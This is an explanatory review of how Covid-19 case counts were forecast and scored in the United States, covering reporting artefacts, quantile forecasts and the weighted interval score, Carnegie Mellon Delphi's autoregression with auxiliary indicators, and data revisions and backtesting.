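# Machine-learning forecasts of Covid-19 case counts from real-time data: how linear, vector-autoregressive and neural models performed

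## What was forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Covid-19 case forecasts predict how many new infections health authorities will report in a given place over the coming days or weeks. Forecasting grew quickly in 2020, when university groups, companies and a few individuals began publishing forecasts every week, many of them using the same free, constantly updated file of case numbers. Some used a weighted sum of a few recent values, while others trained neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most recent machine learning. In the United States, the forecasts went to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive run by academic researchers and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Every team submitted in the same format, before anyone knew the outcome.

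Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that infections usually show up in case reports sooner than in death reports. Officials therefore had a particular reason to want case forecasts, which left them more time to act. Cases are also hard to predict because they are reported so early. Forecasters can use last week's cases to predict deaths, but ordinary public-health data contain no comparable early signal for cases. A good record of forecasting deaths is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast cases well.

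### From infection to reported case

A case count is the number of newly reported infections in a place and period, not the number of people infected. An infection is counted only if the person takes a test, the test comes back positive, the clinic or laboratory sends the result to a health department, and the department publishes it. Some infections are missed at each step. People without symptoms may never take a test, and people who test at home may never report the result. The share of infections counted also changes over time, so a county that opens new test sites can report more cases in a week even if no more people caught the virus than the week before.

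Lopez and colleagues note that the definition of a reported case also changed during the pandemic and differed between states, for reasons that included laboratory capacity and home testing. Denton County in Texas, for example, included positive home tests in its dashboard total, but Johns Hopkins University's *COVID-19 Data Repository*, which the Hub used for scoring, excluded them. Either choice is defensible, but forecasters have to know which count their forecasts will be scored against.

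Weekdays matter because American states dated each case by the day they reported it, which came after the day of the test. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, looked at 13 states that kept up mostly daily reporting from March 2020 to February 2022. Together, those states reported the fewest cases on Sundays and Mondays and the most on Thursdays and Fridays. Most American states published with a lag of a day or two, which pushed the weekend dip into the start of the following week. But in Colorado and North Dakota the dip fell on the weekend itself, and the busiest day changed between waves. In the first half of 2021, many other states stopped reporting daily and typically published on four or five days a week.

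Some researchers suspected that the weekly cycle was real and came from when people work and socialise. Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, instead traced the swings in US case counts to daily differences in testing. The clearest evidence comes from British deaths, because officials recorded two dates for each one. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, found a strong weekly cycle when they grouped the deaths by reporting date, but no detectable cycle when they grouped them by the date on the death certificate. This is fairly convincing evidence that reporting caused the cycle in British deaths, but Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that it is only suggestive for cases, since people may prefer to seek a test on some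 days of the week.

Holidays disrupt testing and reporting as weekends do, but more severely. A few days before Thanksgiving 2020, the United States recorded more than 2 million tests in a day; on the holiday itself it recorded under 1.2 million, and on the Friday reported cases were down by about a third, according to Fox 9's *Experts predict COVID-19 numbers may be misleading after the holiday*. Becker's Hospital Review's *COVID-19 data is about to flatten, drop and spike* reported that the COVID Tracking Project, which compiled state figures, had warned people to expect a plateau or drop and then a spike, and not to interpret either as a change in the pandemic itself. A forecasting model cannot adjust for these effects unless somebody builds the adjustment in. Two weeks after the holiday, the Virginia Department of Health (2020) reported that the lag had heavily influenced that week's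 projections, and the University of Virginia team that produced them suggested that the previous week's might be more useful.

### The Johns Hopkins feed

Local health departments published their numbers in many formats, and a group led by Lauren Gardner, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, combined them. The group's first public release, on 22 January 2020, was an online map of confirmed cases, deaths and recoveries, with the underlying data free to download (Gardner 2021, *Tracking COVID-19 in Real-time*). Ensheng Dong, a first-year doctoral student, had built the first version in an afternoon and evening from a single Chinese website (Rasmussen-Torvik 2022, *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*). By July 2020 the team was collecting reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating the map every hour. Programs scraped machine-readable pages, and people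 checked the sources by hand. The group also kept old versions of its files, which later made it possible to check what data a forecaster could have seen on a given day. It stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023.

The feed gave running totals, so users calculated each day's new cases by subtracting the previous day's total. Delphi's *JHU Cases and Deaths*, a guide by the Carnegie Mellon University research group that republished the feed, explains how this could produce misleading daily counts. If a state's total stood at 10,000 on Monday and officials then removed 60 duplicates and added no cases, Tuesday's count would be minus 60. A change in reporting rules could also produce a spike that no outbreak had caused. Lopez and colleagues found negative state or territory counts only twice in their study period, once in Missouri and once in the US Virgin Islands, and excluded both. They also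 excluded a week around Thanksgiving 2021 in which Florida's count was zero.

Weekly totals remove most of the weekday pattern, since every week contains one of each day, but they do little for holidays. The Hub's weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday, so a week's count was the running total on its Saturday minus the previous Saturday's. The Hub also told teams in advance which data it would treat as the truth. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports that, for deaths, the Hub announced it would score forecasts against the Johns Hopkins data and encouraged teams to train their models on them.

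### Forecasts as quantiles

A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. An official who reads "1,000 cases" also needs to know how likely 2,000 is, so hub teams submitted quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall at or below with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster who gives 1,500 as the 0.9 quantile estimates a 90% chance of 1,500 cases or fewer.

For cases, the Hub asked for seven quantiles. The 0.50 quantile is the median, the forecaster's central guess. The other six form three prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles enclose a 50% interval, the 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles an 80% interval, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles a 95% interval. Teams submitted a separate set of quantiles for each horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is. The evaluation by Lopez and colleagues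 covers horizons of one to four weeks. Teams could forecast cases for the nation, for states and territories, and for 3,143 counties and county equivalents. A team that covered every county at four horizons had to produce about 88,000 numbers a week.

In earlier contests such as the CDC's influenza challenge, forecasters spread their probability over fixed bins, for example ranges of disease activity. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that bins only work if everybody can agree on sensible ones beforehand, which was hard in an emergency when outcomes varied so much between places and from month to month. Quantiles avoid this problem because their values adjust to the scale of the outcomes. But the influenza contests' usual score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, could not be calculated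 from seven quantiles, because they do not determine the probability of one exact outcome.

### Three families of model

Write $y_t$ for the case count in week $t$, $h$ for the horizon, and a hat for a forecast. A linear autoregression (AR) predicts a series as a weighted sum of its own recent values:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = c + b_0\,y_t + b_1\,y_{t-1} + b_2\,y_{t-2}$$

The computer chooses the constant $c$ and the weights $b$ to fit past data. If it sets $b_0$ to 1 and everything else to zero, the forecast is "no change". To forecast quantiles, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, fit an equation of this form once for each quantile.

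A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series together, each from the recent values of all of them:

$$\hat{\mathbf y}_{t+1} = \mathbf c + A_0\,\mathbf y_t + A_1\,\mathbf y_{t-1}$$

Here $\mathbf y_t$ is a list of counts, say for ten neighbouring counties, and each $A$ is a square table of weights, so a rise in one county can raise the forecast for another. However, a vector autoregression over ten counties needs a hundred weights for each past week it uses, compared with ten in total for ten separate autoregressions.

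A recurrent neural network reads a series step by step and carries a learned summary forward:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, y_t), \qquad \hat y_{t+h} = g(s_t)$$

The summary $s_t$ is a list of numbers. Training fits the functions $f$ and $g$, which can be nonlinear, unlike a weighted sum. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a common type of recurrent network, with extra parts that control how much of the old summary it keeps at each step.

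### The naive baseline

The natural comparison for all of these is the naive baseline, which forecasts that the latest reported value will continue. In the Hub's version, the median for each of the next four weeks equals last week's count. The spread around the median is based on the errors of earlier forecasts made this way, so the intervals are wide where counts have fluctuated sharply.

The baseline is a fair minimum standard because it tells a health officer nothing new. Anyone with the data feed can compute it in seconds, without epidemiology or machine learning, so a model that fails to beat it offers no improvement on last week's number. The comparison also accounts for how hard the forecasts are, since the baseline faces the same places, weeks and reporting noise as the other models. Because the baseline includes prediction intervals, the other models must also do well on uncertainty,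 not just on the central estimate.

The no-change baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because counts in neighbouring weeks are usually similar and its forecast is often close at a horizon of one week. During a surge its median lags behind the actual counts, although its wide intervals reduce the penalty. A model can beat the baseline on average by doing slightly better in quiet weeks, even though forecasts are needed most during surges.

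### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside a forecaster's prediction intervals. Out of 200 outcomes, about 190 should fall inside the 95% intervals. If only 120 do, coverage is 60% and the forecaster was badly overconfident. Calibration is a more general term, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level. Forecasts are also miscalibrated when coverage is too high, as when 50% intervals contain 90% of outcomes, though this does less harm.

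Coverage figures deserve some caution. Outcomes in the same week are not independent tests, because one national surge can push case counts in dozens of states above their intervals together. High coverage also doesn't make a forecast useful, since an interval from zero to the state's population would always contain the outcome. Users want intervals that are both reliable and narrow, and the forecasting literature calls narrowness "sharpness". A sharper model is not always more reliable. Bracher and colleagues compare two models from the 2016–17 influenza season whose 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of outcomes. The second model was further from the stated 80% but scored clearly better on the measure that the Hub later used.

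### The weighted interval score

That measure is the weighted interval score (WIS), a penalty for wide intervals and for outcomes outside them. Lower is better. Take a single interval with lower end $l$ and upper end $u$, and let $\alpha$ be the probability left outside it (0.05 for a 95% interval). If the outcome is $y$, the interval's own score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval})$$

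where the distance is zero if $y$ lies inside. The WIS combines the scores of $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Each interval therefore contributes $\alpha/2$ times its width, plus the distance, if any, by which the outcome falls outside it. The factor $\alpha/2$ is a quarter for a 50% interval and a fortieth for a 95% interval. The WIS is in units of cases, and if a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, it equals the size of the error. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

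Suppose two forecasts both have a median of 1,000. The narrow one has a 50% interval of 900–1,100 and a 95% interval of 700–1,400. The wide one's are 700–1,300 and 300–2,000. With two intervals, $K + \frac12$ is 2.5. In the interval columns below, the first number is the penalty for width and the second is how far the outcome fell outside the interval.

| Cases reported | Forecast | Half the median's error | 50% interval | 95% interval | Total | WIS (total ÷ 2.5) |
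|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | Narrow | 300 | 50 + 500 | 17.5 + 200 | 1,067.5 | 427 |
| 1,600 | Wide | 300 | 150 + 300 | 42.5 + 0 | 792.5 | 317 |
| 1,050 | Narrow | 25 | 50 + 0 | 17.5 + 0 | 92.5 | 37 |
| 1,050 | Wide | 25 | 150 + 0 | 42.5 + 0 | 217.5 | 87 |

Both forecasters made the same central guess, so their scores differ only because of how wide their intervals were. The narrow forecast scored 50 points better when the guess was nearly right, but 110 points worse when cases were 60% above it. A forecast of 1,000 with no interval would have scored 600 in the second case. The narrow forecast does better for any outcome between 775 and 1,225 and worse outside that range.

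Papers differ in whether they average the terms or add them up. Bracher and colleagues divide by $K + \frac12$, as here. McDonald and colleagues report a sum, and on their scale the scores for 1,600 cases are 2,135 and 1,585, five times as large. With the Hub's seven quantiles the factor is seven. Nobody should compare raw scores across papers without checking this, but ratios between forecasters come out the same either way. (McDonald and colleagues in fact print two versions of the sum and treat them as equal, although one counts the median's error twice as heavily as the other. Anyone who averages that version gets 547 and 437 here instead of 427 and 317. The wide forecast still comes out ahead.)

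The WIS penalizes overconfidence less than one might expect. In a place where every week brings either 1,050 or 1,600 cases, the narrow forecaster has the lower average WIS as long as the high number occurs in fewer than five weeks out of 16. If it occurs in one week out of five, the narrow forecasts average 115 and the wide ones 133, even though the narrow 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time. A good average WIS therefore doesn't prove that the intervals are trustworthy, so a careful evaluation also reports coverage.

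Bracher and colleagues acknowledge and defend this leniency. In their example, one forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, and the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score is better for the more spread-out forecast, which gave 190 a slightly higher, though still tiny, probability. The WIS is better for the forecast centred on 80 (88, against 104 for the other) because that forecast was closer to the outcome. They argue that if the numbers were hospital beds, it would have prompted better preparation. They concede that the logarithmic score may suit a user for whom one badly wrong forecast would be very harmful.

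A raw WIS means little by itself because it grows with the number of cases. A score of 400 would be very bad for a small county but very good for the whole country. The relative WIS adjusts for this by dividing a forecaster's WIS by that of a reference forecast, usually the naive baseline. A value below 1 means the forecaster did better than the reference. McDonald and colleagues divide one average by the other. Because some teams skipped weeks or places, perhaps the difficult ones, Lopez and colleagues compared forecasters in pairs, took the geometric mean of each team's ratios, and rescaled the results so that the baseline scores 1.

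Large states and busy weeks still have most of the influence on a ratio of two averages. Bracher and colleagues think that is right, since predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than predicting 2 when 4 occur. Nash and colleagues instead scored the logarithms of the counts, using a measure closely related to the WIS, so that large states would not outweigh small ones. This choice can change how models rank.

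A forecast's score can also depend on which version of the data the evaluator used, because health departments kept correcting past counts, sometimes by a lot. Vintage data are the data as they stood on the day of the forecast, the only version a forecaster has in real use. Finalized data include later corrections and late reports, and evaluators normally treat them as the truth.

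## A linear autoregression with three inputs: the Carnegie Mellon Delphi study

McDonald and colleagues, most of them members of Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group, wanted to know whether data from outside the public-health system, such as insurance claims and Google searches, could improve case forecasts. They needed a plain model to add the data to, so they built an autoregression that uses only past case rates. They deliberately left out holiday adjustments, outlier corrections and anything nonlinear, and they trained the model only on vintage data.

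The Delphi team forecast new reported cases per day per 100,000 people, averaged over the previous seven days to smooth out the weekday pattern. They did this for 306 hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties that share a hospital system. The regions' populations range from about 125,000 to more than 10 million in the one containing Los Angeles, but they vary much less than those of counties. The team produced forecasts for every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, at every horizon from 7 to 21 days.

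### The equation

Write $Y_{\ell,t}$ for the case rate in region $\ell$ on day $t$, $a$ for the horizon in days, and $\tau$ for the quantile level. The forecast of that quantile is

$$q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a}) = \alpha + \beta_0\,Y_{\ell,t} + \beta_1\,Y_{\ell,t-7} + \beta_2\,Y_{\ell,t-14}$$

The three inputs are the current rate, the rate a week ago and the rate two weeks ago. Each is a seven-day average, so together they cover the last 21 days without overlapping. The constant $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ differ for each combination of seven quantiles and 15 horizons, so the team refitted 105 separate equations every day. Equations fitted separately can produce quantiles that are out of order, such as a 0.9 quantile below the 0.75 quantile. When that happened, the team sorted them.

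The Delphi model predicts each horizon directly, an approach that McDonald (2025) still teaches in *Forecasting and Advanced Topics*. A traditional autoregression instead predicts one step ahead, treats that forecast as data, and repeats the process until it reaches the horizon. CMU Delphi gives a practical reason for the direct approach in the guide to its forecasting software. If a model also uses insurance claims, for example, the step-by-step method needs future claims, which the model doesn't forecast. A vector autoregression would forecast claims too, but CMU Delphi warns that this would probably make the model more variable and could make the forecasts of interest less accurate.

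All regions share the same weights. With 21 days of training data from 306 regions, each equation has 6,426 training samples. One region alone would supply only 21, too few to estimate a 0.975 quantile, which about one outcome in 40 should exceed. The pooled data contain about 160 such outcomes. The samples are far from independent, because seven-day averages on neighbouring days share six days of data and nearby regions tend to rise and fall together. Pooling works only because the model uses rates, which put large and small regions on the same scale. It also means the model can't adjust for local differences.

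The 21-day window is a compromise, since a longer one adapts slowly when the relationship between past and future cases changes, and a shorter one leaves too little data. But the weights also depend on data from before those 21 days. For forecasts 21 days ahead, the newest training sample pairs today's rate with inputs that are at least three weeks old, and the oldest input used in training is 55 days old. If an outbreak turned last week, the weights still mostly reflect how it behaved before.

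### Quantile regression and the WIS

Ordinary regression minimizes squared errors, which steers a forecast towards the average outcome. Quantile regression uses a lopsided penalty instead. If $q$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome, the penalty is

$$\phi_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\[2pt] (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each case by which the outcome exceeds the forecast $q$, and 0.1 for each case by which it falls short. Raising $q$ by one case therefore lowers the loss by 0.9 when the outcome is above $q$ and raises it by 0.1 when the outcome is below. These effects balance when outcomes fall below $q$ nine times as often as above it, which is what a 0.9 quantile means. For the median, the loss weights both errors equally.

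The same penalties add up to the WIS. Take the two ends of a 95% interval, the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles. If the outcome lies inside, their penalties sum to 0.025 times the width of the interval. If it lies outside, the sum also includes the distance to the nearer end. That is exactly what the interval contributes to the WIS, and the median contributes half its error, as before. With seven quantiles and the scaling of Bracher and colleagues,

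$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{2}{7}\sum_{\tau}\phi_\tau(y,q_\tau)$$

The Delphi team trained its model on the same score it later used to judge the forecasts. A model trained on squared errors, with intervals added afterwards, lacks that advantage. Training on the score still doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since the weights that would have scored best over the past three weeks may do poorly over the next three.

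### How far it beat "no change"

The plain autoregression beat the naive baseline on average at every horizon from 7 to 21 days, but not by much. McDonald and colleagues report that their best models improved on the baseline's average WIS by about 20%, falling to about 10% at the longest horizons. The models that reached 20% used an added indicator. The plain autoregression gained less at the short horizons, where the indicators helped most.

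Scoring forecasts of case rates instead of counts stops the most populous regions from dominating the average, although places and weeks with high rates still have more influence. McDonald, Bien and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very bad forecasts. Their main conclusions barely changed (*Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*).

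### Why the model lags at turns

A version with two inputs shows the problem. Suppose the weights are 1.3 on this week's count and −0.3 on last week's (illustrative values, not Delphi's fitted ones). The forecast is then this week's count plus 0.3 times the change from last week.

| Last week | This week | Autoregression | Naive baseline | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 230 | 200 | 400 |
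| 200 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 50 |

The autoregression's forecasts are too low when cases are rising and too high when they are falling, because it carries forward only part of the last change while an epidemic can keep multiplying. It is still closer than the baseline in both rows. Its error is larger when cases change direction. If cases reach 200 and then drop to 150, its forecast of 230 is off by 80, while the baseline is off by only 50. The model can't adjust until the 150 is in the data, when its next forecast falls to 135.

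Larger weights of 2.5 and −1 get both rows of the table exactly right, but they also turn a flat series of 100 cases into a forecast of 150. With a third input, as in the Delphi model, weights of 3.5, −3.5 and 1 forecast doubling, halving and flat counts exactly, but they amplify noise. If a reporting backlog lifts this week's count from 100 to 110 in an otherwise flat series, the model with these three weights forecasts 135 cases, while the model with the original, smaller weights forecasts 113. Such blips are much more common than exact doublings, so fitting to real data will usually favour the smaller weights.

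The Delphi forecasts show the same lag. On 15 October 2020, as New York City was entering its second wave, the model's 50% interval contained the coming rise, but its median was clearly too low. McDonald and colleagues call this fairly typical of all their models, with medians too low in upswings and too high in downswings.

Part of that pattern comes from sorting the forecasts by what happened afterwards. If a region's count next week is equally likely to be 80 or 125, a median forecast of 100 is reasonable, but it will be too low whenever cases rise and too high whenever they fall. Even an ideal forecaster would therefore show some lag of this kind.

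McDonald and colleagues counted a region as rising if its case rate was at least 25% above the previous week's, and as falling if it had dropped by more than 20%. Their models generally scored worse in rising periods than at other times, but the baseline did much worse still, so they all beat it comfortably. In falling periods the models fared poorly against the baseline, and the plain autoregression was the worst of all. A plausible reason, which McDonald and colleagues did not test, is that the models shared weights across regions. Cases were rising across much of the country that autumn, so those weights would have projected growth even in regions where cases had begun to fall.

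### Five added indicators

Each added indicator enters the equation in the same way as the case rate, with its current value and its values 7 and 14 days earlier:

$$q_\tau(Y_{\ell,t+a}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\,Y_{\ell,t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\,X_{\ell,t-7j}$$

Here $X$ is the indicator and the $\gamma$s are its weights. The team tried the indicators one at a time. It chose measures that should change before a positive test appears in the official count, or at least at the same time. Three came from medical insurance claims, including two from the claims processor Change Healthcare. Delphi ran the survey with Facebook.

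| Indicator | What it measures | Effect on the case forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, confirmed Covid | Share of outpatient visits with confirmed Covid-19 | Among the largest gains at short horizons |
| Doctor visits, Covid-like illness | Share of outpatient visits mainly about Covid symptoms, from other claims data | Among the largest gains at short horizons, but some very poor forecasts in rises |
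| Change Healthcare, Covid-like illness | The same share, from Change Healthcare claims | Almost none on average |
| Facebook survey | Estimated share of people who know somebody ill in their community | Moderate gains, and the largest of the five at long horizons |
| Google searches | Searches about loss of smell or taste | Moderate gains, and the only average improvement in rising periods |

Only one of the two measures of Covid-like illness helped, although they should be nearly interchangeable. The likely cause is backfill. Doctors' offices often file claims weeks late, and the early Change Healthcare figures were the less reliable of the two. With finalized data, the two measures performed about equally well.

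In most regions an indicator improved the score slightly, by 2.5% to 10%, but in a few scattered regions it made the forecasts markedly worse. Different indicators helped in different parts of the country, so McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model combining all five, which they did not build, might do considerably better.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than McDonald and colleagues imply when they use the word "undoubtedly" in answering their title question. They ran a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether one forecaster's advantage over another is larger than chance would explain. On the ordinary average, only the survey passed the usual 5% threshold, with a p-value of 0.006. The p-values for the other four indicators ranged from 0.09 to 0.18. On the geometric mean, all but the Change Healthcare measure of Covid-like illness passed. This suggests that the indicators helped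 in a typical forecast, but that occasional large errors made their average benefit less certain. McDonald and colleagues put little weight on such tests, because an epidemic violates many of the usual assumptions.

### Could random noise have done the same?

Adding almost any variable to a regression, even a useless one, can change its forecasts. The added variable may shrink the weights on past cases and so make the forecasts steadier. This effect, called implicit regularization, could have produced the gains even if the indicators contained no information about Covid-19.

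To check, the team kept each region's own case rates but replaced its three indicator values with three from a randomly chosen region and date in the training data. These fake indicators had realistic values but no connection to the cases being forecast. They gave no noticeable improvement over the plain autoregression, which is good evidence that the real indicators contributed information.

The indicators may have improved the forecasts without giving early warning. A second, independent measurement of how much Covid-19 is around today also improves a forecast, because it averages out some of the noise in the case rate. McDonald and colleagues think this explains why the benefits were much less clear when they repeated the exercise for whole states, where case rates are less noisy. At the state level, only the Google searches improved on the plain model at every horizon.

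The team tried regularizing the model with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and can push the less useful ones to zero. This generally didn't help either, probably because a model with three to six inputs and 6,426 samples is unlikely to fit noise. The result is little evidence of how regularization would affect models with hundreds of weights.

### Less help in a surge

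The Delphi indicators mostly helped when cases were flat or falling, although officials would most want warning of a surge. In falling periods, better scores were associated with lower forecast medians, so the indicators seem to have helped largely by lowering forecasts that were too high. In rising periods, models using several of the indicators did worse than the plain autoregression. The team also measured how far each indicator ran ahead of cases, and this lead tended to be weaker when cases were rising.

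The results over the course of 2020 show the same pattern less clearly. The models using the survey or Google searches gained considerably on the plain autoregression during the July rise, and all five indicator models clearly beat it as that wave receded. In October, as the winter wave built, the plain autoregression gained ground on all five.

Google searches were the exception, since they improved the average score in rising periods too. But they were the only indicator the team did not test under real conditions. Google began publishing the data only in September 2020, and for the rest of that year the figures were at least a week old when they appeared, whereas the study used final values with no delay. McDonald and colleagues argue that the figures had no reason to change after publication and that the delay was avoidable. That is fair if the question is what search data could do in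 principle, but a forecaster in October 2020 couldn't have had those numbers. To protect privacy, Google also withheld figures for regions with too few searches, leaving data for only about 105 of the 306 regions on average. The team entered zeros for the rest.

McDonald and colleagues also tried an easier task, predicting only whether a region's case rate would rise by at least 25% in a week. About 27% of region-days met that definition of a hotspot. Both the Google searches and the survey helped with this task when cases were rising. The accuracy of all the models, with or without indicators, fell towards that of random guessing as the horizon grew.

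### Against the Forecast Hub

McDonald and colleagues say that their plain autoregression was competitive with many of the top case forecasters in the Hub. They tested this in a separate comparison, which they added after a reviewer asked why they had built the study around such a simple model. They retrained the model on state-level data, converted its rates to weekly counts, and scored it only on forecasts that the Hub teams had also made. It beat the Hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' submissions, at shorter horizons but did not keep that lead at longer ones.

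The comparison is reasonably fair, but the Hub teams forecast in real time, while the Delphi team ran its model afterwards. Using vintage data kept later corrections out of the model, but the researchers already knew how 2020 had gone when they chose the design. This is less of a concern because the model was simple and left them few choices to tune. They credit its performance to training on quantiles, the short window, pooling and the use of rates. The model was also close to what the group used in practice. The standard forecaster in the software guide uses each input's current value and its values one and two weeks earlier, and CMU Delphi describes a quantile-regression version of it as "not far from" the one its production team ran for Covid-19.

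Simple autoregressions have stayed competitive since, although the newer evidence concerns hospital admissions, not cases. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, part of a training course, scores the Hub's 2024–25 forecasts against data as of 9 July 2025. A University of Massachusetts autoregression with six past values and shared weights had an average WIS of 47.1, 21% better than the naive baseline's 59.7. The Hub's ensemble averaged 41.2. The course warns against ranking all 19 models this way because many skipped weeks, but these three covered the same places and almost exactly the same weeks. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* also lists the Massachusetts model among the best individual entries.

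The Delphi study doesn't establish whether its intervals were reliable, because neither the paper nor its supplement reports coverage, and intervals can be too narrow even when the average WIS is good. In his 2025 teaching slides, McDonald gives an example of a common problem: 80% intervals that contain the outcome about 60% of the time. But he is describing forecasting in general, and the Covid examples in the slides predict deaths, so his example can't be used to estimate the study's coverage.

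The study also covers only about half a year, before Delta and Omicron. Nationally, its 206 forecast dates contain only one complete wave, in the summer, and the rise of a second. The last forecasts date from 31 December 2020, just before the January decline that, as Lopez and colleagues show, the Hub's national ensemble badly missed. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included Delphi's two leaders, wrote during the Delta wave that forecasts three or four weeks ahead can look accurate for months and then fail for weeks. They wanted to see the Hub's longer-range forecasts tested on both the rise and the fall of another wave before trusting them again.

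## Reporting delays and revised data

The Delphi team trained its models on vintage data because a case count can keep changing for weeks after publication. On 16 July 2020, for example, San Antonio reported 4,810 cases at once after problems had delayed them over the previous two weeks. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) shows the resulting spike in the Johns Hopkins figures for Bexar County, which contains the city. A backlog of that size adds 687 cases a day to a seven-day average for a week. Delphi's Facebook survey, which collected about 350 responses a day in the county, showed a much steadier trend.

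### Why a published count changes

Reported counts change because of backlogs, but also because laboratories send some results late, health departments remove duplicates or change their definition of a case, and audits turn up misclassified and unreported cases. Reinhart and colleagues note that a single audit or cleared backlog can add or remove thousands of cases or deaths.

The effect of a late test result depends on how the health authority dates its cases. If it dates them by test, a late result raises the count for a past day. The counts for the newest days are then always incomplete, and the series can appear to be falling when it isn't, as *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns. If the authority dates cases by report, as American states did in the figures that Johns Hopkins collected, a late result adds to the current day's count. The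 latest count then mixes older and newer infections but isn't always too low, and past counts change only when someone corrects them.

According to Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, Massachusetts usually released its first figure for a given day on the following day, and more than 90% of that day's cases had been added within a week. This delay matters little to forecasters who use weekly totals and can wait a few days, but it is a serious problem for anyone who needs the previous day's count.

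### Regular backfill and erratic corrections

Insurance claims and case counts are revised in very different ways. McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with the hospital region around Charlotte, North Carolina, comparing the versions of two series available between 28 September and 19 October 2020. The share of doctor visits for Covid-like illness, which comes from claims, changed regularly throughout the three weeks, mostly in its recent values and progressively less in older ones. Past values of the reported case rate from Johns Hopkins stayed as first published until 19 October. A major correction that day changed all of them and lowered a spike that had appeared towards the end of the period.

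The claims data first appeared after three to five days, compared with one day for cases, but their errors were more predictable. Reinhart and colleagues found that the median error of the first claims figures was over 10%, and that the estimates typically took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values. Early values could be too high or too low because the indicator is a percentage. In June 2020, they tended to be too high in Arizona and too low in New York. If doctors' offices file claims for Covid visits sooner than claims for routine check-ups, the percentage will be too high until the other claims arrive.

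A statistical model can learn such a pattern, perhaps separately for each state. Case data are much harder to learn from because the large corrections affected a few places on a few dates. A forecaster in Charlotte on 18 October could not have predicted from past revisions that a correction would arrive the next day. Reinhart and colleagues therefore suggest using claims and other independent data to estimate the correct case count while officials are still revising it.

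Revisions also affected many other kinds of data. In *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) tracked 20 indicators and the death count in all 50 states from June to December 2020. They measured the error of a first value as its distance from the final value, divided by the final value, so a count that started at 223 and ended at 404 would have an error of 45%. The median of the indicators' average errors was 32%. The indicators took about four weeks on average to settle within 5% of their final values. Deaths took about three weeks, although their first values were off by only about 5%.

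### The COVIDcast archive

To test a model fairly on past dates, a researcher needs the data that were available on those dates. Many public sources don't keep a convenient record of these earlier versions. Delphi's COVIDcast archive, which opened in April 2020, stores every version of each value, including the Johns Hopkins counts. Each record gives the day the tests or doctor visits took place and the day Delphi issued the value. For the Johns Hopkins cases, the first date is the day they were reported.

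Suppose the case count for 1 October was issued as 100 on 2 October, then revised to 130 on 9 October and to 115 on 19 October. The archive keeps all three values, and an ordinary query returns the latest, 115. A query "as of" 10 October returns 130, the newest value at the time. Delphi's *COVIDcast Epidata API*, the archive's manual, describes this as pretending to have made the query on the earlier date. Users can also request all values issued in a given period, or those issued a fixed number of days after the date they cover.

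Delphi stopped adding new data to the old version of its service on 22 September 2026 but still serves that version's historical data. For data on the new service, the *V3/V4 to V5 Migration Guide* lists one function for snapshots as of a past date and another for the full revision history.

### An honest backtest

A backtest runs a forecasting model on past dates to estimate how well it would have done. Delphi's guide to epipredict, its forecasting software, works through one. The steps are:

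1. Choose a past forecast date, such as 1 August 2020, and retrieve all the data as of that date.
2. Check where each series ends. In the guide's claims data, the latest value available on 1 August was for 25 July, so a forecast for 14 days ahead had to reach 21 days beyond the data.
3. Build the training examples from this snapshot alone and fit the model.
4. Make the forecast and save it.
5. Move to the next forecast date, retrieve a new snapshot and start again.
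6. When the data have settled, score all the saved forecasts against the finalized values.

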